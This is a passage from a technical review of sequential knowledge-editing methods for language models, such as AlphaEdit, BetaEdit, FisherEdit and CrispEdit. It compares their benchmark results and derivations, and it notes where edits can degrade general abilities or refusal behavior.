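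AlphaEdit also falls short of its original scores on medical facts. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, edited models to correct their wrong answers to medical exam questions, and asked off-topic questions that each model had previously answered correctly. After a single AlphaEdit edit, the Llama models still answered 73% to 87% of these off-topic questions correctly. Efficacy was 33% to 48%. Some of the lost answers may be noise, since GRACE, which doesn't change the original weights, also kept only 76% to 93% on the same models.

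### Beyond 3,000 edits

Fang and colleagues stopped at 3,000 edits, but Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 on four models. Each cell below gives CounterFact efficacy and specificity in percent, followed by the MMLU F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7.8 / 89.5 / 0.61 | 99.3 / 69.0 / 0.62 | 49.0 / 49.5 / 0.52 | 69.4 / 52.9 / 0.11 |
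| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 / 87.1 / 0.54 | 97.5 / 66.5 / 0.09 | 48.2 / 46.7 / 0.09 | 47.5 / 44.9 / 0.00 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 / 0.19 | 99.8 / 75.7 / 0.17 | 48.3 / 51.4 / 0.16 | 97.8 / 62.2 / 0.16 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1 / 78.1 / 0.17 | 99.5 / 66.1 / 0.10 | 49.2 / 51.3 / 0.10 | 48.5 / 51.8 / 0.13 |

Llama3-8B's general abilities held up through 3,000 edits, as Fang and colleagues had reported, and then declined. Its MMLU score was 0.42 after 6,000 edits and 0.19 after 7,000. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 0.61 to 0.15 between 5,000 and 6,000 edits, and its score on XSTest, the refusal test, dropped over the same range.

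Llama3.2-3B doesn't fit Suresh and Hariharan's conclusion that AlphaEdit degrades models gradually and avoids the sudden collapse of earlier editors. After the first 1,000 edits, its MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16. Its F1 score for judging the sentiment of film reviews fell from 0.85 to 0.33, which is what a model would get on an evenly balanced two-way test by always giving the same answer. Yet after 2,000 edits it had 97.5% efficacy and a specificity close to Llama3-8B's, so anyone checking only the edit scores would have missed the damage.

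GPT-J and GPT2-XL lost little on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but both scored below 0.2 before any editing, so their scores had little room to fall.

The drop at 5,000 edits is harder to interpret. Efficacy fell to between 48% and 49% in all four models, but GPT-J then recovered to 97.8%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space might fill up at around 5,000 edits, but leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real.

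A fault in the 5,000-edit evaluation seems more likely than a real recovery between 5,000 and 10,000 edits. The score at 10,000 covers all the edits so far, so even if the last 5,000 all succeeded, about 96% of the first 5,000 must also have been in place. Roughly half of those first edits had failed at the earlier check, and nobody had redone them. GPT-J's general scores also show no matching dip at 5,000 edits, and Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% efficacy at that point on a stricter test.

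The 10,000-edit result for Llama3-8B is better supported. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also tested AlphaEdit with 10,000 edits in batches of 100 and measured 66.78% efficacy and 51.79% specificity, within three points of Suresh and Hariharan's figures.

### The incoherent text

One part of the original results did not replicate. Fang and colleagues reported a consistency score of 32.40 for text that the edited Llama3-8B generated about its new facts, but Suresh and Hariharan got 3.44 and found the text incoherent.

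Suresh and Hariharan found a possible fault in the released code. Its text-generation function sets up a batch of prompts using the length of the shortest one. For longer prompts, this may misalign the cache of intermediate results the model uses as it writes. The unedited Llama3-8B scored only 3.55 with the same code, so editing can't be the only cause of the low scores. When they switched to a standard generation function, the unedited models' scores moved closer to the published ones, but the edited models' text stayed incoherent. They could not determine whether another fault or the editing was responsible.

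Results from Lyu and colleagues suggest that Suresh and Hariharan's low consistency score came from a problem in the setup. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama3.2-3B, Lyu and colleagues measured a consistency of 32.92, while Suresh and Hariharan measured 1.77. But Lyu and colleagues also measured a low score, 4.59, after 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B. AlphaEdit probably leaves a model able to write coherently after 2,000 edits, but not after 10,000.

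### Updating the projector as edits accumulate

Where AlphaEdit only penalizes changes to earlier edits, EvoEdit extends the projection to cover each new batch. After writing a batch with keys K, it computes PK, the part of those keys that lies in directions still open for editing. It then finds a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span this part, stacks them as the columns of Q, and removes them from the projector:

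P′ = P − QQᵀ

If the columns of Q span those of PK, the new projector maps the batch's keys to zero. P leaves every column of Q unchanged, so QᵀK = QᵀPK. Therefore QQᵀK = QQᵀPK = PK, and P′K = PK − PK = 0. Later updates of the form ΔP′ leave those facts unchanged. In practice, EvoEdit drops the weakest directions in PK, so the protection is again approximate.

Each new fact can use up one of a limited number of open directions. In the earlier example with two-number keys, the first edit would take the only open direction and leave none for a second. Llama3-8B starts with about 14,300 open directions, and 10,000 edits could use up to 10,000 of them. Facts with overlapping keys would use fewer.

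Lyu and colleagues found only small gains over AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B after 2,000 edits, with specificity of 69.99% compared with 67.88%. The difference was much larger after 10,000:

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 66.78 | 58.27 | 51.79 |
| EvoEdit | 98.29 | 91.21 | 63.91 |

Early edits survived later ones better under EvoEdit than under AlphaEdit. With edits applied one at a time, accuracy on the first 100 facts fell by 53% under AlphaEdit between the 100th and the 2,000th edit, and by 2% under EvoEdit. EvoEdit was also about two to three times faster in most settings, because it inverts a small matrix whose size depends on the batch, while AlphaEdit inverts one with 14,336 rows.

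EvoEdit protects new facts better, but it doesn't fix the leakage on the original Wikipedia keys because it still starts from AlphaEdit's approximate projector. Liu and colleagues tested a related method that refreshed the projector every 1,000 edits to cover past edits but put no penalty on the preserved keys. With edits made one at a time, Llama3-8B collapsed within 5,000 edits. EvoEdit succeeded at 10,000 edits in batches of 100, so its result may not carry over to single edits.

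### Using the null space of the weights

*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) does not use the Wikipedia sample. It restricts updates to the null space of the weight matrix W itself, the input directions for which W currently gives zero output. In Llama3-8B, W turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096, so at least 10,240 independent directions of this kind must exist. Finding them requires only the weights, whereas collecting the statistics for AlphaEdit took Eskandar and colleagues about 56 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

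LOKI also chooses which layers to edit for each fact. It scores every layer by how strongly the layer's internal vectors depend on the model's final-layer output and how weakly they depend on the input, then picks the highest-scoring layers. These are mostly later than the ones AlphaEdit edits. LOKI then trains on the new fact by gradient descent, projecting each step onto the null space of W and capping the total size of the change.

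The theoretical case for this is weaker than AlphaEdit's. Eskandar and colleagues argue that any direction the training keys never used must lie in the null space of W. But protecting old knowledge requires the converse, that the old keys never used any direction in the null space of W. For example, suppose W is the row (1, 0) and a preserved key is (1, 1), so W returns 1. The update (0, 1) lies in the null space of W, but adding it to W changes the output for that key to 2.

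Eskandar and colleagues find that the null space of W is closer to AlphaEdit's approximate null space than a random subspace of the same size is. In their experiments, removing the projection from LOKI lowered locality after 1,000 single ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. This effect is much larger than the one Yang and colleagues found for AlphaEdit's projector, perhaps because LOKI's projector removes up to 4,096 directions, while AlphaEdit's removes a few dozen.

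In the same test, LOKI averaged 0.89 across success on the edited prompts, success on paraphrases, and locality, compared with 0.76 for AlphaEdit. The gap was wider when the edits replaced hallucinated text with correct passages. After 600 of these edits to the same model, AlphaEdit's locality was 0.05 and LOKI's was 0.85.

LOKI preserved more than AlphaEdit in some tests, but less on Temporal, a dataset that tests how edits carry over to a different kind of text. After 75 edits to GPT-J, locality was 0.81 with LOKI and 0.97 with AlphaEdit. LOKI's edits succeeded more often (0.98 compared with 0.87), but its locality had already fallen to 0.82 after the first ten.

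## Penalties on the size and direction of the weight change

A soft constraint doesn't forbid harmful changes as AlphaEdit's projection does. It gives each one a cost, and the editor accepts that cost whenever the new fact gains more from the change. MEMIT's penalty on preserved keys works this way. A ridge penalty is simpler and depends only on the total squared size of the update:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + μ‖Δ‖²

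The solution is Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + μI)⁻¹, which is MEMIT's formula with μI in place of λK₀K₀ᵀ.

### What raising the penalty does

Suppose again that keys are pairs of numbers and that an edit should raise the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) by 1. The preserved keys are now (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), so the sample uses both directions, but the second one less.

| Penalty | Weight | Update | Edit error | Squared change on preserved keys |
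|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.1 | (0.20, 1.06) | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| MEMIT | 1 | (0.15, 0.82) | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Ridge | 0.1 | (0.55, 0.73) | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Ridge | 1 | (0.30, 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Raising either penalty's weight reduces the side effect but leaves more of the edit undone. For a single edit, a higher weight shortens the update without changing its direction. The direction depends on the kind of penalty. Ridge updates point along the edit key, while MEMIT's lean toward the direction that the sample uses less. For the same amount of editing, the ridge update causes about 50% more squared change on the preserved keys than MEMIT's.

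*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much of an edit MEMIT achieves. A single edit at one layer produces the fraction q/(λ + q) of the wanted change, where q = k₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k₁. In the example, q is 2.92, so λ = 1 gives 74%. Keys along lightly used directions have a high q, so the same λ can block one edit and barely restrain another. On CounterFact with λ = 15,000, edits with a low q tended to fail and do little damage, while edits with a high q tended to succeed but disturb neighboring facts more.

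In long runs, a penalty that is too weak also loses edits, because the damage accumulates. The same paper introduces an editor named GEdit, which blocks the most heavily used directions and penalizes changes along the rest. After 10,000 single edits to Llama3-8B, raising its penalty weight from 5,000 to 15,000 increased efficacy from 66.1% to 76.3%, but at 50,000 efficacy fell to 38.6%. Specificity rose throughout, from 3.9% to 7.4% and then 16.7%, compared with about 22% before editing. (These are strict scores, which count only the model's top prediction.)

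GEdit's full version therefore chooses a separate λ for each edit, so that every edit achieves about the same fraction of its target. Adding this rule to a version of MEMIT that also protects past edits raised its efficacy on GPT-J from 26.7% to 78.1% after 10,000 edits. The rule helped AlphaEdit less on Llama3-8B, where it only delayed the collapse from 2,000 edits to 5,000.

### RECT and PRUNE

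Two methods from 2024 trim the update after it is computed, without changing the editor's objective. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed RECT to prevent what they call overfitting, where an edited model recalls its new facts but gets worse at unrelated tasks. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the entries in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value, and after 15 edits, 72.8% of them had.

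RECT ranks the entries of an update by their size relative to the original weights, |ΔW/W|, keeps the top k%, and sets the rest to zero. It would therefore keep a change of 0.02 to a weight of 0.05 before a change of 0.1 to a weight of 2. Keeping the top 40% retained over 94% of editing performance and preserved summarization and question answering better than the full update did. Keeping only 20% could damage the edits. Sentiment analysis remained a problem, and Gu and colleagues left open whether RECT would work for larger numbers of edits.

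In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed PRUNE for longer sequences of edits, where they saw a few directions of the accumulated update grow very large. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. In Llama-2-7B, the largest singular value of MEMIT's accumulated update rose from 23 after 100 edits to 935 after 200. A matrix's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Their theorem bounds how far a key would have to move to keep returning its old value after an edit, and the bound grows with the condition number.

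PRUNE leaves W alone and shrinks any singular value σ of the accumulated update that exceeds W's own largest, m. The replacement is

m + log_α(σ) − log_α(m)

For example, when m and α are both 10, a singular value of 1,000 becomes 12. After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B, performance on four general tasks was near zero without PRUNE but close to the unedited model's with it.

The theorem limits the disturbance, but a low condition number doesn't show that stored knowledge survived. For example, swapping two rows of W would leave every singular value unchanged but disrupt the layer's output.

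RECT and PRUNE both do poorly in 2026 comparisons. In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues edited Llama3-8B one fact at a time. After 300 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 84% for RECT, 88% for PRUNE and 99.3% for MEMIT with protection for past edits. By 5,000 edits, RECT and PRUNE scored zero on all three models tested. In *FisherEdit*, Yang and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct in batches of 100 and measured efficacy with the looser two-way comparison. After 1,000 edits, efficacy was 33.9% for RECT, 35.5% for PRUNE and 99.8% for AlphaEdit.

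On Qwen2.5-7B, PRUNE's efficacy, generalization and specificity match ROME's to two decimal places, which suggests that PRUNE had no effect there. That would happen if PRUNE ran on top of ROME and no singular value exceeded the limit.

The *BetaEdit* comparison also favors MEMIT, because RECT and PRUNE ran without protection for past edits. In the GEdit experiments, Liu and colleagues gave all three that protection. After 10,000 single edits to GPT-J, efficacy was 30.2% with RECT, 28.5% with PRUNE and 26.7% with neither. In batches of 20, it was 80.2%, 81.5% and 82.4%, respectively. Limiting the update seems to add little once an editor protects its earlier edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) argues that RECT works too locally, on individual parameters, to protect general abilities over long sequences of edits.

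### Protecting past edits

History-aware editors add the keys of past edits to the matrix that the formula inverts. For single edits, MEMIT's update at step t becomes

Δₜ = rₜkₜᵀ(kₜkₜᵀ + Σₛ₍ₛ<ₜ₎ kₛkₛᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

where rₜ is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. The sum makes it costly to change the output for any earlier edit key, so new updates turn away from those keys.

As expected, the history terms protect earlier edits, but they also protect general abilities. After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, BetaEdit had 95.6% efficacy and an MMLU score of 59.8 with these terms, compared with zero efficacy and an MMLU score of 10 without them.

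Liu and colleagues explain this with a theorem about the total weight change. It assumes that edits don't conflict, meaning that no two updates point in opposing directions (⟨Δᵢ, Δⱼ⟩ ≥ 0 for every pair, where the brackets multiply matching entries and add the results). The theorem states that the history-aware total is then smaller after any number of edits above one:

‖ΣΔₜ with history‖ < ‖ΣΔₜ without history‖

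The idea of the proof is easiest to see by expanding the squared size of the total:

‖ΣΔₜ‖² = Σ‖Δₜ‖² + 2Σₛ₍ₛ<ₜ₎⟨Δₛ, Δₜ⟩

The second sum measures overlap between updates. Without the history terms, edits with similar keys keep changing the weights in the same direction, and these overlaps add up. The history terms reduce the overlap by steering each new update away from earlier keys.

Less overlap alone doesn't prove the theorem, though, because an update that avoids earlier keys may have to be larger. Suppose K₀K₀ᵀ is the identity matrix, the edit keys are (1, 0) and then (0.96, 0.28), and each edit must raise its key's current output by 1. With λ = 1, the history term reduces the size of the total change from 0.99 to 0.83. With λ = 0.01, it increases the size from 1.96 to 3.07, even though the updates don't conflict. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, such as a sufficiently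 strong penalty. At the usual λ of 15,000, the measured total change over 2,000 edits was smaller with the history term.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether any extra constraint would work as well. They tried three alternatives: MEMIT-30000, which doubles λ; MEMIT-R, which replaces the past edit keys with keys from randomly chosen edits; and RECT. All three slowed the growth of the total change somewhat but notably reduced editing performance. MEMIT-R is the most informative comparison because it adds a similar penalty in directions unrelated to the edits already made. Its weaker result suggests that the direction of the penalty matters as well as its strength.

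The non-conflict assumption is most plausible when every edit concerns a different subject, as in CounterFact and ZsRE. When the researchers attached edits to the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", many edits had similar keys. Even with history, efficacy on Llama3-8B was 54.7% after 300 edits, and the model had collapsed by 2,000 edits. Several edits about one person could cause the same problem, since they would share a subject token.

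### BetaEdit

BetaEdit combines these penalties with AlphaEdit's projection. It restores MEMIT's penalty on preserved keys to limit the leakage that the approximate projector allows, and it keeps the ridge penalty and the history terms. It also recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits to cover the facts edited so far. With P as the current projector and Kₚ as the past edit keys, the update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(μI + (K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)P)⁻¹

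These are its strict CounterFact scores for edits made one at a time, with efficacy, generalization and specificity in that order, in percent:

| Model | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 96.8 / 70.4 / 19.0 | 89.0 / 62.4 / 15.1 | 73.2 / 57.4 / 10.2 |
| GPT-J | 98.8 / 74.0 / 13.9 | 96.6 / 52.8 / 6.8 | 86.0 / 41.8 / 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 / 73.5 / 13.0 | 90.3 / 60.1 / 8.0 | 78.5 / 54.8 / 3.8 |

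BetaEdit prevents collapse much better than it preserves neighboring facts. After 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B still had an MMLU score of 57.4, but its specificity had fallen by more than half, from 21.8%. Qwen3-4B's specificity fell from 14.0% to 3.8%. On ZsRE, whose unrelated questions are an easier test, Llama3-8B kept 96.6% efficacy with no loss of specificity.

At 5,000 edits, history-aware MEMIT was nearly as good on Llama3-8B and generalized slightly better (65.4%), so the penalties alone can be enough for that many edits. The projection seems to matter more by 10,000 edits, when MEMIT had collapsed on that model. Adding BetaEdit's updated projector to MEMIT and two related editors kept all three working at 10,000 edits.

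BetaEdit also depends on a suitable λ. Across 5,000 edits to Llama3-8B, λ values of 0 and 10 left both efficacy and specificity near zero, while a λ of 10,000 preserved specificity but weakened the edits.

GEdit did better at 5,000 edits on the same model, with 96.4% efficacy and about the same specificity as BetaEdit (15.0%). GEdit's projection blocks thousands of the 14,336 directions, while AlphaEdit's blocks a few dozen. Early in the Llama3-8B run, GEdit changed the preserved keys' values more in total than history-aware MEMIT did, yet it kept more neighboring facts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GEdit leaving the most heavily used directions untouched. If they are right, the total change in those values is an incomplete measure of the harm.

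### Behavior that the penalties don't identify

Beyond the edited facts, the papers that introduced RECT, PRUNE, BetaEdit and GEdit test general abilities such as arithmetic reasoning, summarization and answering multiple-choice questions. They don't test refusals, toxicity or the treatment of demographic groups. The closest evidence on refusals is the drop in Llama3-8B's XSTest score under AlphaEdit, but the model's general abilities were failing at the same time, so we can't infer much from the drop about refusals in a model that otherwise works.

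A ridge penalty treats two changes of equal size the same, even if one weakens a refusal and the other has no visible effect. MEMIT's penalty distinguishes between directions only by how much the sampled text uses them. This can leave behavior outside the sample less protected than a ridge penalty would. In the first example above, suppose a harmful request produces the key (0, 1). For the same amount of editing, MEMIT's update changes the output for that key by 37% more than the ridge update does, because MEMIT shifts the change into the direction that the sample uses less. An editor could add keys from harmful requests to K₀, which would at least penalize changes to their values at the edited layer.

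A model's loss of general ability is also a poor guide to how well it still handles evidence. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, compared a model's preference for its remembered answer with its preference for the answer in a supplied passage. A thousand MEMIT edits did more harm on this measure (0.102) than random weight changes did (0.088), even though the edits lowered the model's MMLU score only from 0.628 to 0.605 and the random changes lowered it to 0.373.

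## Penalties on the change in output: KL divergence, Fisher information and curvature

Limiting the size of a weight change limits its side effects only indirectly. An editor can instead penalize changes in the model's output, usually measured by KL divergence. For one prompt, let p be the model's probabilities for the next token before the edit and q its probabilities afterward. Then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

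where the sum covers every possible token y. The result is zero if the edit leaves all the probabilities alone, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose a model refused a request with probability 0.99 before an edit and 0.50 after it. The divergence is 0.64 nats with the original model first and 1.61 nats with the edited model first. The first version is most sensitive to answers that the original model often gave and the edited model has dropped, while the second is most sensitive to new answers that the original model almost never gave.

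### The KL terms in ROME and MEND

ROME's KL term is meant to preserve the model's sense of what kind of thing the subject is, for example that a university is a university. The edited model's distribution is the first argument of the divergence. ROME applies the term while searching for the new value v₁, before W has changed, so the term can't measure how the later weight change affects other subjects.

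An edit can also distort other facts about its subject. Meng and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Microsoft as the developer of Sonic Drift 2, a video game by Sega. One sample from the edited model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. After the same edit, text from the larger GPT-J still described it as a game.

MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), puts the original model first in the KL divergence and uses the KL term to train a separate network that makes the edits. This editor network starts from the change that ordinary fine-tuning would make. For one token, that change is a multiple of δuᵀ, where u is the vector entering a weight matrix and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The network alters u and δ, and the product of the altered vectors becomes the edit. Handling two vectors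 takes much less computation than handling a whole matrix.

Each training step for the editor network works as follows:

1. Sample a fact to edit, a paraphrase of it, and an unrelated input.
2. Let the editor network compute the edited weights.
3. Add two losses: 0.1 times −log of the probability of the new answer to the paraphrase, and the KL divergence between the original and edited models on the unrelated input.
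4. Adjust the editor network to reduce the total. The original model's weights stay fixed.

The KL term applies only during this training. When a user later requests an edit, the network produces it in a single pass, and nothing checks how much that edit changes the model's other outputs.

Mitchell and colleagues also tried adding the KL term directly to fine-tuning. In a test on GPT-J, each edit gave a Wikipedia passage a new continuation, and the model also had to produce that continuation from a shortened version of the passage. Plain fine-tuning succeeded 80% of the time, fine-tuning with the KL term 36%, and MEND 88%. The KL term barely reduced the damage to GPT-J's predictions of ordinary text. It helped more on GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, where it removed most of that damage but lowered edit success from 55% to 40%. (Both kinds of fine-tuning stopped after at most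 100 steps, which may have held back the version with the penalty.)

MEND's main weakness is that it samples its unrelated inputs at random. After an edit that made Andrés Manuel López Obrador the president of Mexico, one model also named him as vice president. A random question is rarely this close to the edited fact, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their locality examples are not hard enough to prevent such mistakes.

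MEND also fails over long sequences of edits. After Ikram and colleagues used it to make 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *CrispEdit*, the model answered none of the edited questions correctly and scored zero on a test of school mathematics. The training loop above covers only a single edit to an intact model, so it doesn't train the editor network to avoid or repair accumulated damage.

### How an average can hide a lost behavior

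Editing methods that use KL divergence usually average it over calibration data, the text or questions used to determine what to preserve. This average can stay small even when the model loses a rare behavior.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 calibration prompts are harmful requests, and that the model can only refuse or comply. An edit lowers the probability of refusal from 0.95 to 0.05 on those 10 prompts and changes nothing else. On each of them, the divergence is

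0.95 log(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.95) ≈ 2.65 nats

but the average over all 1,000 is only 0.0265. A mild change spread over every prompt produces about the same average:

| Change after the edit | KL on each affected prompt | Average over 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal falls from 0.95 to 0.05 on 10 prompts | 2.65 | 0.0265 |
| A two-way answer shifts from 0.50 to 0.39 on all 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

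An editor that minimizes the average would penalize these two outcomes almost equally. If the calibration data included no harmful requests, the first outcome would incur no penalty.

### From KL divergence to Fisher information

Editors such as MEMIT can solve directly for an update Δ because every term in their objective is quadratic in Δ. KL divergence isn't quadratic, but it is approximately quadratic for small updates. The approximation uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply a model's output probabilities respond to a small change in each parameter.

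Write the edited weights as one long vector w, and the update as u. For a single prompt, the divergence is

ℓ(u) = Σ p_w(y) log p_w(y) − Σ p_w(y) log p_{w+u}(y)

At u = 0 the two sums cancel, so ℓ(0) = 0. Only the second sum depends on u, so the slope at u = 0 is

−Σ p ∇log p = −Σ ∇p = −∇(Σ p) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The first term that survives is therefore the second derivative, −Σ p ∇²log p. Differentiating log p twice gives

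∇²log p = ∇²p / p − (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ

Multiplying by −p and summing over y removes the first part, since Σ ∇²p is also zero. The second part is the Fisher information matrix:

F = Σ p (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ

For a small update, then, KL ≈ ½uᵀFu. Averaging F over the calibration prompts gives the same approximation for the average divergence.

The Fisher approximation to KL divergence is accurate only for small changes. Suppose a single number z sets the probability of refusal through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The Fisher information for z is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 when p = 0.95. If p falls to 0.94, the approximation gives 0.00088 nats and the true value is 0.00094. If p falls to 0.05, the approximation gives 0.82 nats, less than a third of the true 2.65.

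Fisher information also shrinks as the model becomes more certain, and in the same example it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.001 at p = 0.999. A Fisher penalty could therefore give little protection to weights that control a very firm refusal. This is partly reasonable, because a firm refusal takes a larger change in z to overturn, but long runs of edits can produce large changes.

### FisherEdit

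FisherEdit uses this approximation in place of AlphaEdit's projection. In Llama-3-8B, the edited matrix at one layer has about 59 million entries, so the full F would have more than 10¹⁵. Yang and colleagues keep only its diagonal, which gives each weight its own sensitivity Fᵢⱼ. With R = V₁ − WK₁ as before, the editor minimizes

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²

The first two terms serve the same purpose as in AlphaEdit. The third penalizes changes to sensitive weights more heavily than changes to other weights. If every Fᵢⱼ were 1, it would be an ordinary ridge penalty.

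Keeping only the diagonal of F loses information about how weights act together. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights, and every entry of F is 1. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 doesn't change the output, while raising both by 1 changes it substantially. With the full matrix, the penalties for these two updates are 0 and 2, but with the diagonal alone, both are 1.

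Since each row of W has its own sensitivities, each row of the update needs its own solution:

δᵢ = rᵢK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λDᵢ)⁻¹

Here δᵢ and rᵢ are row i of Δ and R, and Dᵢ is the diagonal matrix with row i of F on its diagonal. A standard algebraic identity replaces inverting a 14,336-row matrix with solving a smaller problem that has one row for each current or past edit key. This saves time over 1,000 edits, but the savings shrink as edits accumulate.

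Yang and colleagues estimate F once, before editing, from 1,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For each question they compute the gradient of the loss on the correct answer and square its entries, then average the results over all the questions. Computing F took 17.7 minutes, compared with 10.8 hours of preparation for AlphaEdit. Reusing the same F seems safe for runs of this length, because after 1,000 edits 72% to 75% of the most sensitive tenth of the weights were still in that group, and updating F after every batch slightly lowered the scores.

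These are the results after about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, with efficacy, generalization and specificity in that order, in percent:

| Model | AlphaEdit | FisherEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99.79 / 90.15 / 73.25 | 99.90 / 90.92 / 75.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100.00 / 64.15 / 66.36 | 99.90 / 71.08 / 66.66 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 99.48 / 75.84 / 72.76 | 99.38 / 79.53 / 73.33 |

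FisherEdit's clearest advantage is in generalization, which is odd because what it adds is a penalty meant to preserve other behavior. Its gain in specificity on Llama looks fragile. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the edits in three random orders, average specificity was 73.91% for FisherEdit and 73.75% for AlphaEdit, while FisherEdit still led on generalization by 2.5 points.

That also weakens the evidence for the Fisher weights. In the original order of edits, setting every Fᵢⱼ to 1 lowered specificity from 75.68% to 72.22%, and replacing only the top 1% of sensitivities with a typical value lowered it to 74.03%. These drops suggest that the sensitivities carry useful information. But reshuffling the edits lowered FisherEdit's specificity by about as much as replacing the top sensitivities did, so the comparison needs to be repeated with the edits in other orders.

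The advantage was larger on RippleEdits, a dataset for checking other facts about the edited subject. On Olmo, specificity was 42.28% with FisherEdit and 33.39% with AlphaEdit. In one of the paper's examples, an edit changed Anthony Deakin's occupation from researcher to art dealer. Asked where he had studied, the model edited with FisherEdit still answered the University of Liverpool, while the one edited with AlphaEdit answered that it was "known only to a few".

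FisherEdit also kept Llama's scores steady on six general tests, including programming, science questions and following instructions. Llama's scores fell after editing with AlphaEdit on programming and on a set of graduate-level science questions. Yang and colleagues did not test refusals or the treatment of demographic groups.

### CrispEdit's constraint

CrispEdit, from February 2026, starts with a limit on the damage instead of a price for it. Ikram and colleagues state the problem as

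minimize L_edit(w) subject to d(L_cap(w), L_cap(w₀)) ≤ ε

L_edit is the loss on the new facts, and L_cap is the loss on a calibration set that stands in for the model's general capabilities. The original weights are w₀, d measures the difference between the two losses, and ε is the amount of change the editor allows.

The simplest choice of d is the plain difference in loss. Near w₀ this has a linear part and a quadratic part, and the linear part vanishes only if training had brought the loss on the calibration data to a minimum. Large language models rarely reach one. Ikram and colleagues avoid the problem with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the linear part. If b holds the scores that the original model gives to each possible token, and a the scores from the edited model, the divergence is

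D(a, b) = ℓ(a) − ℓ(b) − ⟨∇ℓ(b), a − b⟩

where ℓ is the loss as a function of the scores. It measures how much the loss has changed beyond what its slope at b would predict.

For the loss that language models normally use, this turns out to be KL divergence again. The loss on a correct token y is ℓ(a) = A(a) − a_y, where A(a) = log Σ exp(aⱼ). The a_y part is linear, so it drops out. The gradient of A at b is the vector of the original model's probabilities p, which leaves

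D(a, b) = A(a) − A(b) − ⟨p, a − b⟩ = KL(p‖q)

with q as the edited model's probabilities. The correct token has disappeared from the formula. CrispEdit's constraint therefore preserves what the model did on the calibration text, whether or not it was right.

For a small update u, the average divergence is about ½uᵀGu, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix:

G = average of JᵀHJ

J describes how the scores change with the weights, and H describes how the loss curves as the scores change. A small step along a direction u with high curvature, uᵀGu, changes the output a lot. With this loss, G equals the Fisher information F, so FisherEdit and CrispEdit start from the same matrix and simplify it in different ways.

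### The K-FAC projection

FisherEdit keeps only the diagonal, while CrispEdit uses the K-FAC approximation, which builds G for each layer from two smaller matrices. The first is the average of kkᵀ over the keys entering the layer. MEMIT and AlphaEdit use the same matrix, up to scale. The second is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output, so it measures how strongly different changes in that output affect the rest of the model. Each direction for a weight change pairs an input direction with an output direction, and the curvature along it is the product of their eigenvalues.

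Suppose there are two input directions with eigenvalues 10 and 1, and two output directions with eigenvalues 5 and 0.1. AlphaEdit blocks the input direction with eigenvalue 10, and CrispEdit blocks any product above 2:

| Input eigenvalue | Output eigenvalue | Curvature | AlphaEdit | CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | Blocked | Allowed |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | Allowed | Blocked |
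| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Allowed | Allowed |

The difference is in the middle rows, where CrispEdit allows a change for common keys if later layers barely respond to it, and blocks a change for rarer keys if later layers respond strongly.

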